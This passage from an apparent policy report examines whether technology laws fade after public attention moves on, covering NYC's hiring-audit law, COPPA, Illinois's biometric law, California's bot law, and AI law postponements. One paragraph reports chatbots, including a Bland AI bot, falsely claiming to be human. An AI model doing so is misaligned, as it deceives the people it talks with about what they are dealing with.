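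Counts of published audits also give no sign that most employers complied at first and then stopped. Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that a search soon after the law took effect had found results from five companies. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find as of early November 2024 and had 44 reports covering 116 bias audits, including reports from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or about ten. The searches used different methods, so the increase from five companies to 44 reports may be partly due to more thorough searching.

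The DCWP enforced other laws aggressively at the same time, so a general lack of resources can't be the whole explanation. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026) described 2025 as a historic year for worker protection. The department conducted 1,230 investigations for consumers and workers and won $44.4 million for more than 24,000 workers. Starbucks alone agreed to a $38.9 million settlement over a work scheduling law.

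Starbucks workers could see that their schedules had changed, and the department could get them money. A successful case about a missing bias audit would produce a modest fine and a document on a website. Officials who want visible results therefore have good reason to choose the schedule case, even if they consider both laws important. Frontier AI laws have a similar disadvantage, because a missing safety framework rarely harms anyone the state can identify and compensate.

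### What New York City has done since

The audit appeared just before Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026. Mamdani appointed Samuel Levine, who had directed consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the DCWP. The city increased the department's authorized staff from 484 in its preliminary budget to 561 in the next version. Levine told the Council in May that this was the highest in the department's history.

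But the number of people working there fell from 425 in March to 409 in May, leaving 152 authorized jobs vacant. Authorized headcount is therefore a poor measure of enforcement, although hiring takes time and the vacancies don't mean the expansion has failed. The first group of new positions will also go toward implementing major new laws, which leaves the remaining staff to cover the older ones.

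In both budget testimonies, Levine described cases against delivery apps, deceptive businesses and employment agencies that had exploited job seekers, as well as new rules on hotel fees and debt collection. He mentioned no case under Local Law 144, which also covers employment agencies. DCWP (2026) announced citywide inspections and notices to more than 270 of these agencies in February, but the campaign was about predatory practices such as illegal fees. It showed that the department could contact a whole industry without waiting for complaints.

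City Hall's interest in AI grew during the year. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees. In May, Council Member Julie Won proposed an AI oversight office inside the DCWP that would take complaints and recommend enforcement actions. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described Levine's AI strategy as emphasizing enforcement of existing laws.

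By November the department also had a research and analytics division, which WilmerHale expects to help with complex investigations (*Don’t Try This in New York City*, 2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. Companies may therefore start complying before the department brings a case, because they expect enforcement. If the department does begin enforcing Local Law 144, neglect will have come first and stronger enforcement after public scrutiny, nearly the reverse of what we would expect if enforcement faded with public attention.

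Information is also missing about the city's own use of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes another state audit, which examined the city's reliance on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A spokesperson for the technology office replied that the city's latest annual report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. Without an independent list, however, nobody can tell whether agencies are reporting more honestly or have just bought more software.

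### Federal agencies and data brokers

US federal agencies have also missed legal duties on AI. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University checked how the government had carried out the AI in Government Act and two executive orders on AI. They divided these into 45 requirements, looked for public evidence that officials had met each one, and could verify fewer than 40%. They also examined transparency duties at up to 220 agencies and found that nearly half had not published the required inventory of their AI uses.

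An unverified requirement may still have been met, because an agency can do the work without publishing it. The inventories provide firmer evidence of noncompliance, because some agencies without one were demonstrably using machine learning and therefore had something to list. The students in New York could not make a similar check because they had no independent way to learn which employers used a covered tool.

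The Stanford results mostly indicate that compliance was weak from the start, since agencies that never published an inventory had no earlier compliance to abandon. However, President Trump issued both orders in his first term and signed the act in December 2020, while many of the deadlines fell under President Biden. Biden's administration may have cared less about Trump's instructions, and a study at a single point in time can't separate that effect from poor preparation.

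Reporting later improved. Congress wrote the inventory requirement into a statute in December 2022, and the White House budget office's inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 AI uses, over twice as many as the year before. Agencies' rapid adoption of AI accounts for some of the increase. Even so, officials do not appear to have gradually abandoned this duty during those years.

Comparing state registries is another way to find missing companies. California, Oregon, Texas and Vermont require registration by data brokers, which collect and sell information about people who are not their direct customers. In 2025, two privacy groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, compared the four states' lists. Of the companies registered in at least one state, 291 were missing from California's list, 309 from Vermont's, 475 from Oregon's and 524 from Texas's.

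A company that registers as a data broker in Vermont but not in California has not necessarily broken the law, because the states define brokers differently and the company may not do business in both. But by registering in Vermont, it has at least acknowledged that it is a data broker there, so California officials have a reason to ask why it is absent from their list. Comparing the state lists would still miss any broker that had registered nowhere.

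The comparison also can't show whether registration had become worse, because the groups compared the lists at only one point in time. California's record suggests that enforcement there increased. The attorney general ran the state's registry from 2020 until a specialized privacy agency took it over in 2024. The agency soon began bringing cases against brokers that had failed to register, for which the law allows a fine of $200 a day. Registration fees supported the agency's work, and violations were fairly easy to prove because it could check whether a broker was on the list.

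A similar comparison could help check compliance with frontier AI laws once the New York and Illinois statutes take effect. Because the three states' thresholds are so similar, a developer that published a safety framework under one law but claimed to be exempt from another would need to explain the discrepancy. Detecting unreported incidents this way would be much harder, since a developer could omit the same incident from its reports in all three states.

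## Histories of technology statutes after public attention moved on

The history of a law over decades can sometimes show whether enforcement used to be stronger, which an audit of a single year can't. This section compares four technology laws passed between 1972 and 2018. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought children's privacy cases for about 25 years. Illinois's biometric privacy law was almost unused until private lawyers began suing under it, and prosecutors may never have used California's law on bots.

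### The office that lost its budget

The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give Congress early warning of the good and bad effects of new technologies. The act grew out of about a decade of concern among some legislators rather than a single accident or scandal. They worried that they relied on the president's experts to judge the president's own proposals. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that "faceless technocrats in long, white coats" were making decisions that belonged to Congress. In the 1972 debate, Representative Chuck Mosher said that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive agencies.

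The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress and had no enforcement role. It studied subjects at the request of committee chairs or its own board, which had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, it began with a budget of $2 million and 42 staff in fiscal 1974. From 1978 to 1991 it reported between 123 and 143 staff. Over its lifetime it produced about 750 reports and other documents.

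The Office of Technology Assessment's funding fell only 5% from its 1992 peak, from $35.1 million to $33.4 million in 1995 (both in 2019 dollars), so there was little sign in its budget that it would soon close. Congress then provided $3.6 million, not adjusted for inflation, to close the office, and that money ran out in February 1996.

Critics had complained for years that the office was slow, biased or unnecessary. As early as 1979, Senator Jim Sasser, chair of the subcommittee that handled its budget, said colleagues' questions had made him doubt the need for it. But Congress cut its funding only after Republicans won both chambers in 1994. *Fact Sheet* (Graves and Schuman, 2019) links the cut to a political pledge to reduce congressional staff. *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (Harvard's Ash Center, 2024) calls it part of a "largely symbolic cost-savings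 effort".

Congress made the cut openly and never repealed the 1972 act. An office like this is easier to end than a statute because its funding expires every year. If Congress deadlocks and passes nothing, the statute stays in force but the office closes.

To reopen the office, Congress would not need a new statute, only to appropriate money and appoint a new board and advisory council. In 2019 the House approved $6.0 million, about a sixth of the office's peak budget after inflation, but the final spending law included nothing. By then Congress had a partial substitute in the Government Accountability Office, its auditing agency, which produced 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019 and planned to expand its new science office from 49 analysts to 140. Thirty years after the closure, Bunk History's *Tech Policy Could Be Smarter and Less Partisan* still described it as a loss.

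The 1972 act meets only the first of the three tests for fading, that the law is still in force. It placed no duties on companies, so they had nothing to violate. Congress cut off the office's money in a public vote, not through neglect. In practice this was close to a repeal, but a count of repealed statutes would not include the act.

### Twenty-five years of children's privacy cases

In June 1998 the FTC recommended that Congress give parents control over the personal information that websites collected from their children. Marketers were using the internet to reach children directly, often without their parents' knowledge. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) that year. It requires websites and online services aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's information. The FTC enforces the law and state attorneys general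 can also sue, but parents can't, according to *A Legal Guide to Privacy and Data Security 2026*.

According to FindLaw's *FTC Imposes Largest COPPA Civil Penalties to Date*, the FTC settled its first three COPPA cases in 2001 for a total of $100,000. By the end of January 2008 it had brought about a dozen, a little under two a year. Most of the early defendants in the FTC's case list, *Children's Privacy*, were ordinary businesses whose websites attracted children. They included Hershey and the maker of the Etch A Sketch drawing toy, along with a popcorn company.

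The list has no cases between February 2004 and September 2006, so anyone who judged the law in August 2006 could reasonably have thought that its enforcement had faded. The FTC then applied the law to social networking sites, which barely existed when Congress passed it. The agency brought a case against Xanga, a blogging and social networking site, in September 2006 and another against Imbee, a social network for children, in January 2008.

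Staffing figures are available only from much later. In 2022 Congress asked the FTC how many people worked on COPPA, partly because children had spent more time online during the pandemic. *Federal Trade Commission Report to Congress on COPPA Staffing, Enforcement and Remedies* (2022) estimated that the equivalent of 9 to 11 full-time staff worked on the law, with no unit devoted entirely to it. In the five years to May 2022, the agency had 80 formal investigations open and announced 11 cases. Ten alleged violations of the COPPA rule, and the other accused a game company of falsely claiming to belong to an approved compliance program.

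Eleven cases in five years is 2.2 a year, slightly more than in the early period, so by this measure enforcement did not decline. But there were far more websites and apps for children by 2022, so any one operator was probably less likely to face a case. Galvin and Hacker would call this policy drift if the number of investigators had failed to keep up with the industry. Without staff figures for the early years, nobody can tell how well staffing kept up.

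Penalties grew much more than the number of cases. Google and its subsidiary YouTube agreed in 2019 to pay $170 million, including $34 million to New York State. However, companies can pay much less than the official penalties. The makers of the Recolor coloring app, the game developer HyperBeard and the advertising platform OpenX agreed to penalties totaling $14.5 million, but the settlements required them to pay only $2.25 million. In at least two of these cases, the FTC suspended the rest because the company could not afford it.

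The FTC has remained active since then. Epic Games, the developer of Fortnite, agreed to pay $520 million, according to Compliance Week's *All Children's Online Privacy Protection Act articles*, though part of that concerned claims that it had tricked players into making purchases. In September 2025 the FTC announced cases against Disney and the toy company Apitor within two days. Disney's case involved a $10 million penalty, according to Compliance Week's *All COPPA articles*. Reed Smith's *It's all about the kids* puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation per day.

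The FTC has kept bringing COPPA cases under presidents of both parties, whereas enforcement by the CFPB and the EPA fell steeply after a change of administration. Protecting children is popular with both parties, which probably helps. The FTC can also update the detailed rule it enforces. In 2010 it asked the public whether changes in technology called for a new version, and the revised rule that took effect in 2013 added photographs and location data to its definition of personal information. An agency with this power can limit how outdated a law becomes without waiting for Congress.

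COPPA meets the first two criteria for fading, because it remains in force and the FTC keeps finding apparent violations. It does not meet the third, because there is no sign of a lasting decline in enforcement. Enforcement may have dipped in the mid-2000s, but it recovered.

### Seven quiet years and a flood of lawsuits

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 followed the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a company that let people pay in shops with a fingerprint. A bankruptcy court had approved the sale of its database. According to the law firm Littler, Representative Kathleen Ryg told the Illinois House that this had left thousands of customers wondering what would happen to their biometric and financial data. Lincoln Daily News' *Court rulings supercharge Illinois' strongest-in-nation biometric* reports that the legislature passed the act unanimously and that records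 show no floor debate in either chamber. The concern was real, but it did not amount to the mass alarm Downs described.

BIPA requires a private company to tell people in writing why it is collecting their fingerprints or face scans and how long it will keep them, and to get their written consent. No agency is responsible for enforcing it. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, plus legal costs.

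Hardly anyone sued under the statute for seven years. In December 2015, a federal court in Illinois wrote that it knew of no judicial interpretation of it. Foley & Lardner's *States Continue to Fill Gaps in Privacy Legislation* counted at least six cases over roughly the next year. A court approved the first reported settlement, for $1.5 million, in December 2016.

The Illinois Policy Institute's *Illinois biometric data law a threat to businesses* traces the change to January 2019, when the Illinois Supreme Court decided *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*. A mother had sued the amusement park company for taking her teenage son's thumbprint without the required consent. The court held that people could sue over a violation without showing further harm. As Sidley (2019) explains, the judges thought large penalties would give companies "the strongest possible incentive" to obey before harm occurred.

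The ruling clearly led to more lawsuits. Lawyers filed 151 class actions in Illinois from January to June 2019 and close to 300 in the whole year, according to ILR, the legal reform arm of the US Chamber of Commerce. But lawyers were already using the law well before the court made it easier to use. ILR says the 2019 total was almost four times the number in 2018, which implies at least 75 class actions that year.

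A better explanation for the first wave is that the technology had spread to new places. Legislators in 2008 were thinking about shops, and their findings, reproduced in Justia's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2019), describe finger scanners in grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. Employers later adopted fingerprint clocks to record working hours, and technology companies began using facial recognition. A worker knows that she scans her finger every morning, and usually knows whether she signed a consent form. Her coworkers will have the same complaint, so a lawyer can bring one case for all of them. By contrast, a job applicant in New York City rarely knows whether an employer has violated Local Law 144.

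In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court made BIPA much more expensive to violate. It ruled in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a company could break the law again every time it scanned the same person. Suppose a worker scans a finger twice a day for 250 days, and the employer has negligently failed to get consent. At $1,000 a scan, the worker could claim:

2 × 250 × $1,000 = $500,000

White Castle, a fast-food chain, estimated that it could owe its workers more than $17 billion. The court suggested that the legislature reconsider the law, and Illinois amended it in August 2024. Repeated scans of the same person by the same method now count as one violation, so the worker in this example could claim only $1,000.

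*Illinois Biometric Privacy Laws* (Recording Law, 2026) says that BIPA remains in force and has produced billions of dollars in settlements. The Illinois Policy Institute complains that lawsuits continue despite the reforms. The law passes the first test for fading and almost certainly the second, although a company that settles does not have to admit a violation. In 2014, there were so few lawsuits that the law would have seemed dead to anyone who looked only at their number. It fails the third test because enforcement rose many years after the alarm over Pay By Touch.

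Texas had a law similar to Illinois's, but only its attorney general could enforce it. The state brought its first case under that law in February 2022, against Facebook's parent company, Meta, after cases in Illinois had shown how much such a claim could be worth. Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. A public enforcer can therefore revive a dormant statute too, but in Texas this took years longer than private lawyers had needed in Illinois.

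### A bot law with no known public enforcement

California's bot-disclosure law, Senate Bill 1001, was a response to alarm about the 2016 presidential election. A legislative analysis noted that Russian agents had published more than 131,000 messages on Twitter and reached 126 million Facebook users with inflammatory posts. The state enacted the law in September 2018, and it took effect in July 2019.

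The law makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. A prosecutor therefore has to prove that the defendant intended both to hide the fact that the account was a bot and to deceive people for one of those two purposes. The law covers only platforms with at least 10 million monthly US visitors. It would have been hard to use against the Russian campaign that inspired it, because the people responsible were beyond California's reach. The Daily Beast's *It's Now Illegal for Some Bots to Pretend to Be Human* raised this problem in 2019.

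The enforcement provisions were even weaker. The text names no enforcer and sets no penalty, as the lawyer Richard Schwartz pointed out in *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (2019), an article for the Association of Business Trial Lawyers. The attorney general can instead use California's general Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. But legislators provided no new office or dedicated staff. An Assembly committee expected the Department of Justice to spend "tens of thousands of dollars" on investigating and prosecuting violations, which Schwartz took to mean less than one full-time lawyer a year.

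An earlier version of California's bot bill would have made violations easier to find. It required platforms to take user reports of suspected bots, respond to them quickly, and report regularly to the attorney general, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2018). Legislators removed these duties before passing the bill, which left the attorney general without a regular source of complaints, the kind of "fire alarm" that McCubbins and Schwartz considered so important.

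No public prosecutor is known to have enforced the law. *Bots* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill to strengthen the law, discusses its purpose and shortcomings but cites no such enforcement. A prosecutor may still have sent a private warning or included a bot claim in a larger case that attracted little notice, and private plaintiffs may have cited the law in suits under other statutes. Near-total disuse is therefore the most plausible reading of the record, but confirming it would require a search of court files across the state.

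Violations of the law are likely, given how easy bots have become to create, but nobody has shown how common they are. Journalists at WIRED got a customer service bot from the company Bland AI to claim that it was human. A Meta chatbot based on a celebrity chef said there was "No AI here", but Meta displayed notices that AI had written the messages, which may have been enough to satisfy the law. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested how often conversational AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks directly, and found large differences between providers. None of this proves that anyone used a bot in California with the intent the law requires.

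Legislators considered fixing the law in 2025. Assembly Bill 410 would have required bots to identify themselves in any conversation where a reasonable person could mistake them for a human, even without proof of intent to deceive. The attorney general and local prosecutors would have enforced it, with a penalty of $1,000 per violation. Microsoft supported the bill, and it passed the Assembly by 77 votes to 2, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). In August the California Senate Committee on Appropriations held the bill instead of sending it to the full Senate. The committee's staff had warned of potentially significant court costs in *Bots* (2025). Those costs may have been the reason, but the committee's decision doesn't prove it.

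This case nearly meets Waddan and colleagues' demanding standard of proof for policy drift. The technology changed enormously, an update was available, and a committee stopped it. However, the law seems to have had so little effect from the start that it is hard to show its effect shrank.

California has added new laws instead. In October 2025 Governor Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. The National Law Review notes that it lets people sue. According to the California Legislature's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), he approved another law on September 28, 2026. It bans large businesses from presenting customer service chatbots as human. The bill's June version allowed penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for later ones, and only public prosecutors could seek them, according to the California Senate Judiciary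 Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). Hacker would call this layering, because the 2018 law remains in force alongside the new ones.

The bot law passes the first test for fading and may pass the second. It fails the third because, like Local Law 144, it never had a period of stronger enforcement to decline from.

### What kept some laws in use

None of the four laws passes all three tests.

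| Law | Who could act on it | Violations continued? | Enforcement fell after attention did? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Assessment Act | Nobody; the office only advised | Companies had no duties to violate | No, Congress openly cut the office's funding |
| COPPA | FTC and state attorneys general | Yes | No lasting fall |
| BIPA | The people affected | Almost certainly | No, it rose |
| California bot law | Public prosecutors, under another statute | Probably | No known enforcement to begin with |

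The laws that stayed in use or came back had people who were paid to enforce them. FTC staff investigate companies as part of their job, and an Illinois lawyer can earn a share of a large settlement. In California, a state lawyer would have to choose a bot case over other consumer fraud cases, then prove intent for a penalty of at most $2,500 per violation. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) predicts a similar problem with a newer California law on AI training data. The attorney general would also have to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, and the state has little expertise in AI.

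Illinois had a private right of action for seven years before people used it much, so the right alone was not enough to ensure enforcement. A standing agency did not guarantee steady enforcement either, as the gap in COPPA cases from 2004 to 2006 shows. Activity under both laws increased as the technology reached new settings, such as workplaces and social networks.

New uses of a technology can revive an old law only if its terms cover them. BIPA applied to fingerprint clocks without amendment because a fingerprint is the same kind of data in a factory as in a grocery store. The bot law fits chatbots poorly because most businesses that use them have no provable intent to deceive anyone about a sale, even if their customers are confused. Generative AI therefore gave legislators a reason to write new laws but gave prosecutors little reason to use the old one. New technologies also prompted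 repeated calls to bring back OTA, but its supporters could not sue to restore its funding.

New incidents seem to have had less effect than new uses. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls that used a fake recording of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the primary. The calls were very close to what supporters of California's bot law had feared, but the law did not apply because the calls went by telephone to people in another state. The Federal Communications Commission responded by extending federal robocall rules to AI voices.

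Four cases are too few to establish which of several possible explanations caused the laws' different outcomes. BIPA combined private lawsuits, fixed damages and violations that people could see, so its history doesn't show how well it would have worked if one of them had been missing. This section compares these four laws because their outcomes differed, so they can't show how common each outcome is. All four are also fairly well known, whereas a law that had truly faded might have left too few records for anyone to write its history. There is no continuous measure of public attention to any of the four subjects, so the third test relies on enforcement records and a rough idea of when the original alarm passed.

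Strong enforcement also put statutes at political risk. Illinois companies ignored BIPA at little cost until about 2016, but once potential damages reached billions of dollars, business groups pressed for changes and the legislature reduced the damages people could claim. The Illinois Policy Institute still wants further reform or repeal. Nobody seems to have mounted a comparable campaign against California's bot law, probably because it has cost companies so little.

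## Technology laws suspended, postponed or overridden in the open

California's bot law attracted no campaign for repeal, but opponents have attacked several other technology laws in public, and often won. These cases support the rival idea that governments weaken laws through public acts while people are still paying attention, rather than letting them fade. Recent examples include a federal law that two presidents declined to enforce, AI laws postponed in Colorado, California and the EU, and several federal attempts to override state laws.

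### The TikTok law

A 2024 federal law gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, until January 19, 2025 to sell the app's US business. Without a sale, app stores and hosting companies could no longer distribute the app or keep it running after that date. Two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court upheld the law 9–0, and the outgoing Biden administration signaled that it would not enforce it, as Techdirt's *SCOTUS* (2025) describes. TikTok was offline for its more than 170 million American users for about half a day that weekend.

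On January 20, 2025, the day he took office, President Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the TikTok law for 75 days. His order, the White House's *Application of Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok*, also ruled out penalties for companies that distributed or updated the app during that time. A memo from the House Republican Policy Committee lists extensions on April 4, June 19 and September 16. On September 25, Executive Order 14352 stopped enforcement for another 120 days, according to PolicyRisk's *TikTok Must Sell to US or Lose App Updates by Year's End* (2025). Together the five orders suspended enforcement for just over a year, until January 23, 2026.

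The law let the president grant one extension of up to 90 days, and only if he certified to Congress that a sale was well under way. Trump's orders instead told the Justice Department not to enforce the law, which makes this an unusually pure case of declared nonenforcement.

Quiet nonenforcement would have been much less useful to the app stores. The law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each user who gets the app through a company that breaks it. If one company had supplied all 170 million users, its maximum penalty would have been:

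170,000,000 × $5,000 = $850 billion

Hardly any company would accept that risk just because prosecutors had said nothing so far. Apple and Google needed a promise they could show to their lawyers.

The suspension ended in a deal. According to a White House fact sheet from September 2025, Trump had found that a new joint venture, with American investors in the majority and ByteDance below 20%, counted as a "qualified divestiture". The statute leaves that finding to the president, so he could declare the violation over without Congress amending the law. By July 2026 the new owners were in place and ByteDance held 19.9%, according to Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026). Government lawyers had by then concluded that a separate ban on TikTok on federal devices no longer applied either, though neither statute has been repealed.

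### Colorado replaced a law that never started

Colorado's AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. A year after the signing, they still had not revised it, and Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and several members of Congress asked them to delay it until January 2027.

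The legislature granted part of that in a special session in August 2025. Senators introduced the bill on August 25 and Polis signed it three days later, according to Plural Policy's *SB 25B-004* (2025). The National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025) reports that the House first voted for a start date of October 1, 2026, then voted 48 to 14 to accept the Senate's date of June 30.

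On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the law. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, the first time it had gone to court against a state AI law. Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause rather than defending the June date, and a federal magistrate judge ordered one on April 27, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports. The order barred Weiser from investigating or penalizing any violation that occurred up to 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the order also covered any replacement law passed in the same session.

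Legislators had two weeks left and no bill before them, but they passed one by a large majority, and Polis signed it on May 14. The new statute drops the old law's duty of care and its requirements for risk-management programs and impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, explain an unfavorable result within 30 days, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. The statute takes effect on January 1, 2027. No company ever had to obey the original act, which Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes in *A view from DC* as "never implemented".

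Enforcement of the replacement law could fade later. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* gives the attorney general sole power to enforce it and appropriates $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is two days a week for a law covering employers, lenders, landlords, insurers and schools, although the office can assign other staff. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has filed and how many companies it has given a chance to fix a violation. But this duty expires on January 1, 2030, so the statute guarantees only two reports. After that, outsiders could find it much harder to notice a decline in enforcement.

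In a letter issued with his department's draft rules in October 2026, Weiser also said that he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies learned to comply. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that such a statement is not binding and gives companies "nothing concrete to plan against". The Chamber asked for at least twelve more months, a formal grace period or staged start dates.

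The objection is fair, because Weiser's last term ends in January 2027, days after the law takes effect, and his successor can ignore the letter. The Chamber's request is also direct evidence that cautious companies value a legal postponement more than an official's promise of leniency, even though they can get the promise without effort.

### Two more postponements

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to label the images, video and audio those systems produce and to offer a free tool for detecting them. The law was due to start on January 1, 2026, but in October 2025 Governor Newsom signed Assembly Bill 853, which moved the date to August 2, 2026. The bill also added duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028. AI Law Tracker still listed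 the August date two and a half weeks beforehand, so the law appears to have taken effect after only one delay, of seven months.

The EU's postponement was longer and affected far more companies. Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit, would have applied from August 2, 2026. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices had another year. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package, and the EU institutions reached a political agreement on it in May 2026. The amendment entered into force on July 27, six days before the first deadline, according to a July report in the National Law Review. It delayed the duties for systems such as those used in hiring by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to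 August 2, 2028.

This amendment also added a ban on AI apps that create fake nude images of real people, which began to apply on December 2, 2026. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. European legislators thus delayed rules in the act that companies did not yet have to obey and, after a widely reported scandal about fake nude images early in the year, toughened a part that the public could easily understand.

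These delays may also have made one another more likely. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the EU agreement among the signs of growing worry about overregulation that led to Colorado's rewrite. A direct influence is doubtful, however, because Polis published his plan for the rewrite in March, two months before the EU agreement.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

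In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Opponents had time to organize before the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the provision.

The same bill became law a few days later with the clause that cut fuel-economy penalties to zero. Both provisions would have disabled existing rules through a large bill that Congress was determined to pass. The moratorium drew governors, state attorneys general and musicians into a national argument and failed, while the fuel-economy clause passed with hardly any discussion outside the car industry. The comparison is imperfect because the moratorium would also have taken power from the states, but it counts against the idea that attention makes open weakening more likely. An attempt to attach AI preemption to the annual defense bill also failed that December.

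Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House followed it in March 2026 with a framework for federal legislation, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the order named only one state law, Colorado's, and gave the Commerce Department until March 11 to publish a review identifying other "onerous" ones. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a federal proposal from July 2026 that still singled out Colorado's act two months after it was repealed.

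The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that has contested every federal preemption move since the executive order, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) that such an order can't cancel a state statute. The administration therefore needs judges or Congress to override state laws, and neither has given it a general victory.

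Whether a law is paused in court has depended largely on whether the state resists. Colorado agreed to a pause, but Minnesota did not when xAI sued on July 27, 2026 over the state's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department supported xAI there too (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The ban still took effect on August 1. On September 4 the judge refused to block it, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed to sue, and xAI appealed (timeline in AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). Because the ruling concerned xAI's delay more than the Constitution, other states can learn little from it about how their own laws would fare.

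Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft on June 4, 2026 that would preempt state AI laws for three years. It is the most prominent bipartisan attempt at preemption in Congress, and it would probably override SB 53. Roll Call reports that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted it or any other general preemption of state AI laws. If it passed, the state laws would not be repealed and could take effect again after three years unless Congress renewed the preemption. Companies would have to decide whether to keep their compliance staff for a law that might return in 2030.

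### Most open changes came early

The table separates successful changes from attempts that failed or remain unresolved. Attention is "high" if the dispute reached many people with no professional interest in it, "moderate" if it mainly occupied politicians, companies and the political press, and "low" if few people besides lawyers and lobbyists followed it. These ratings are rough judgments because no pollster tracked interest in each law.

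| Law and date of change | Type of change | Attention | Had the law taken effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok law, January 2025 | Declared nonenforcement | High | Yes, one day earlier |
| Colorado AI Act, August 2025 | Postponement | Moderate | No |
| California AI Transparency Act, October 2025 | Postponement | Low | No |
| Colorado AI Act, April 2026 | Declared nonenforcement under a court order | Moderate | No |
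| Colorado AI Act, May 2026 | Repeal and replacement | Moderate | No |
| EU high-risk duties, July 2026 | Postponement | Moderate | No |
| State AI laws, July 2025 | Preemption, defeated | High | Some had |
| State AI laws, since December 2025 | Preemption, unresolved | Moderate | Some had |

These cases support the rival expectation well on one point, that governments weaken technology laws openly. They made these changes in public, with dates and signatures. The evidence that they do so while attention is high comes almost entirely from TikTok, an app that half the country used. The AI laws changed when Gallup's technology category was near zero. Where attention was high, the proposal to change the law may have caused it. Few Americans had heard of any state AI law before Congress tried to suspend them all, so a researcher who found a burst of news around an open change could easily mistake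 an effect of the proposal for its cause.

Timing shows a much stronger pattern. Five of the six successful changes came before companies had to comply, and the sixth came a day after. Opponents save the most when a law is changed before they have to comply, because of the preparation costs discussed earlier, and legislators can tell themselves that they are taking nothing away from anyone.

Postponement is neither repeal nor fading. The statute and its duties remain, so it isn't repeal. It isn't fading, or quiet nonenforcement, because the legislature acts publicly and nobody can violate a duty that hasn't begun. A postponed law automatically fails the second and third of the three tests for fading.

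Delays can have very different results. California's was short, came with an expansion of the law, and apparently ended with the law in operation. Colorado's gave opponents five more months, and the original act was gone before those months ended. The Affordable Care Act's tax on expensive health plans was also postponed, twice, and then repealed. In November 2025, the Colorado and California AI laws both had new start dates in the summer of 2026, and little indicated that only one would survive.

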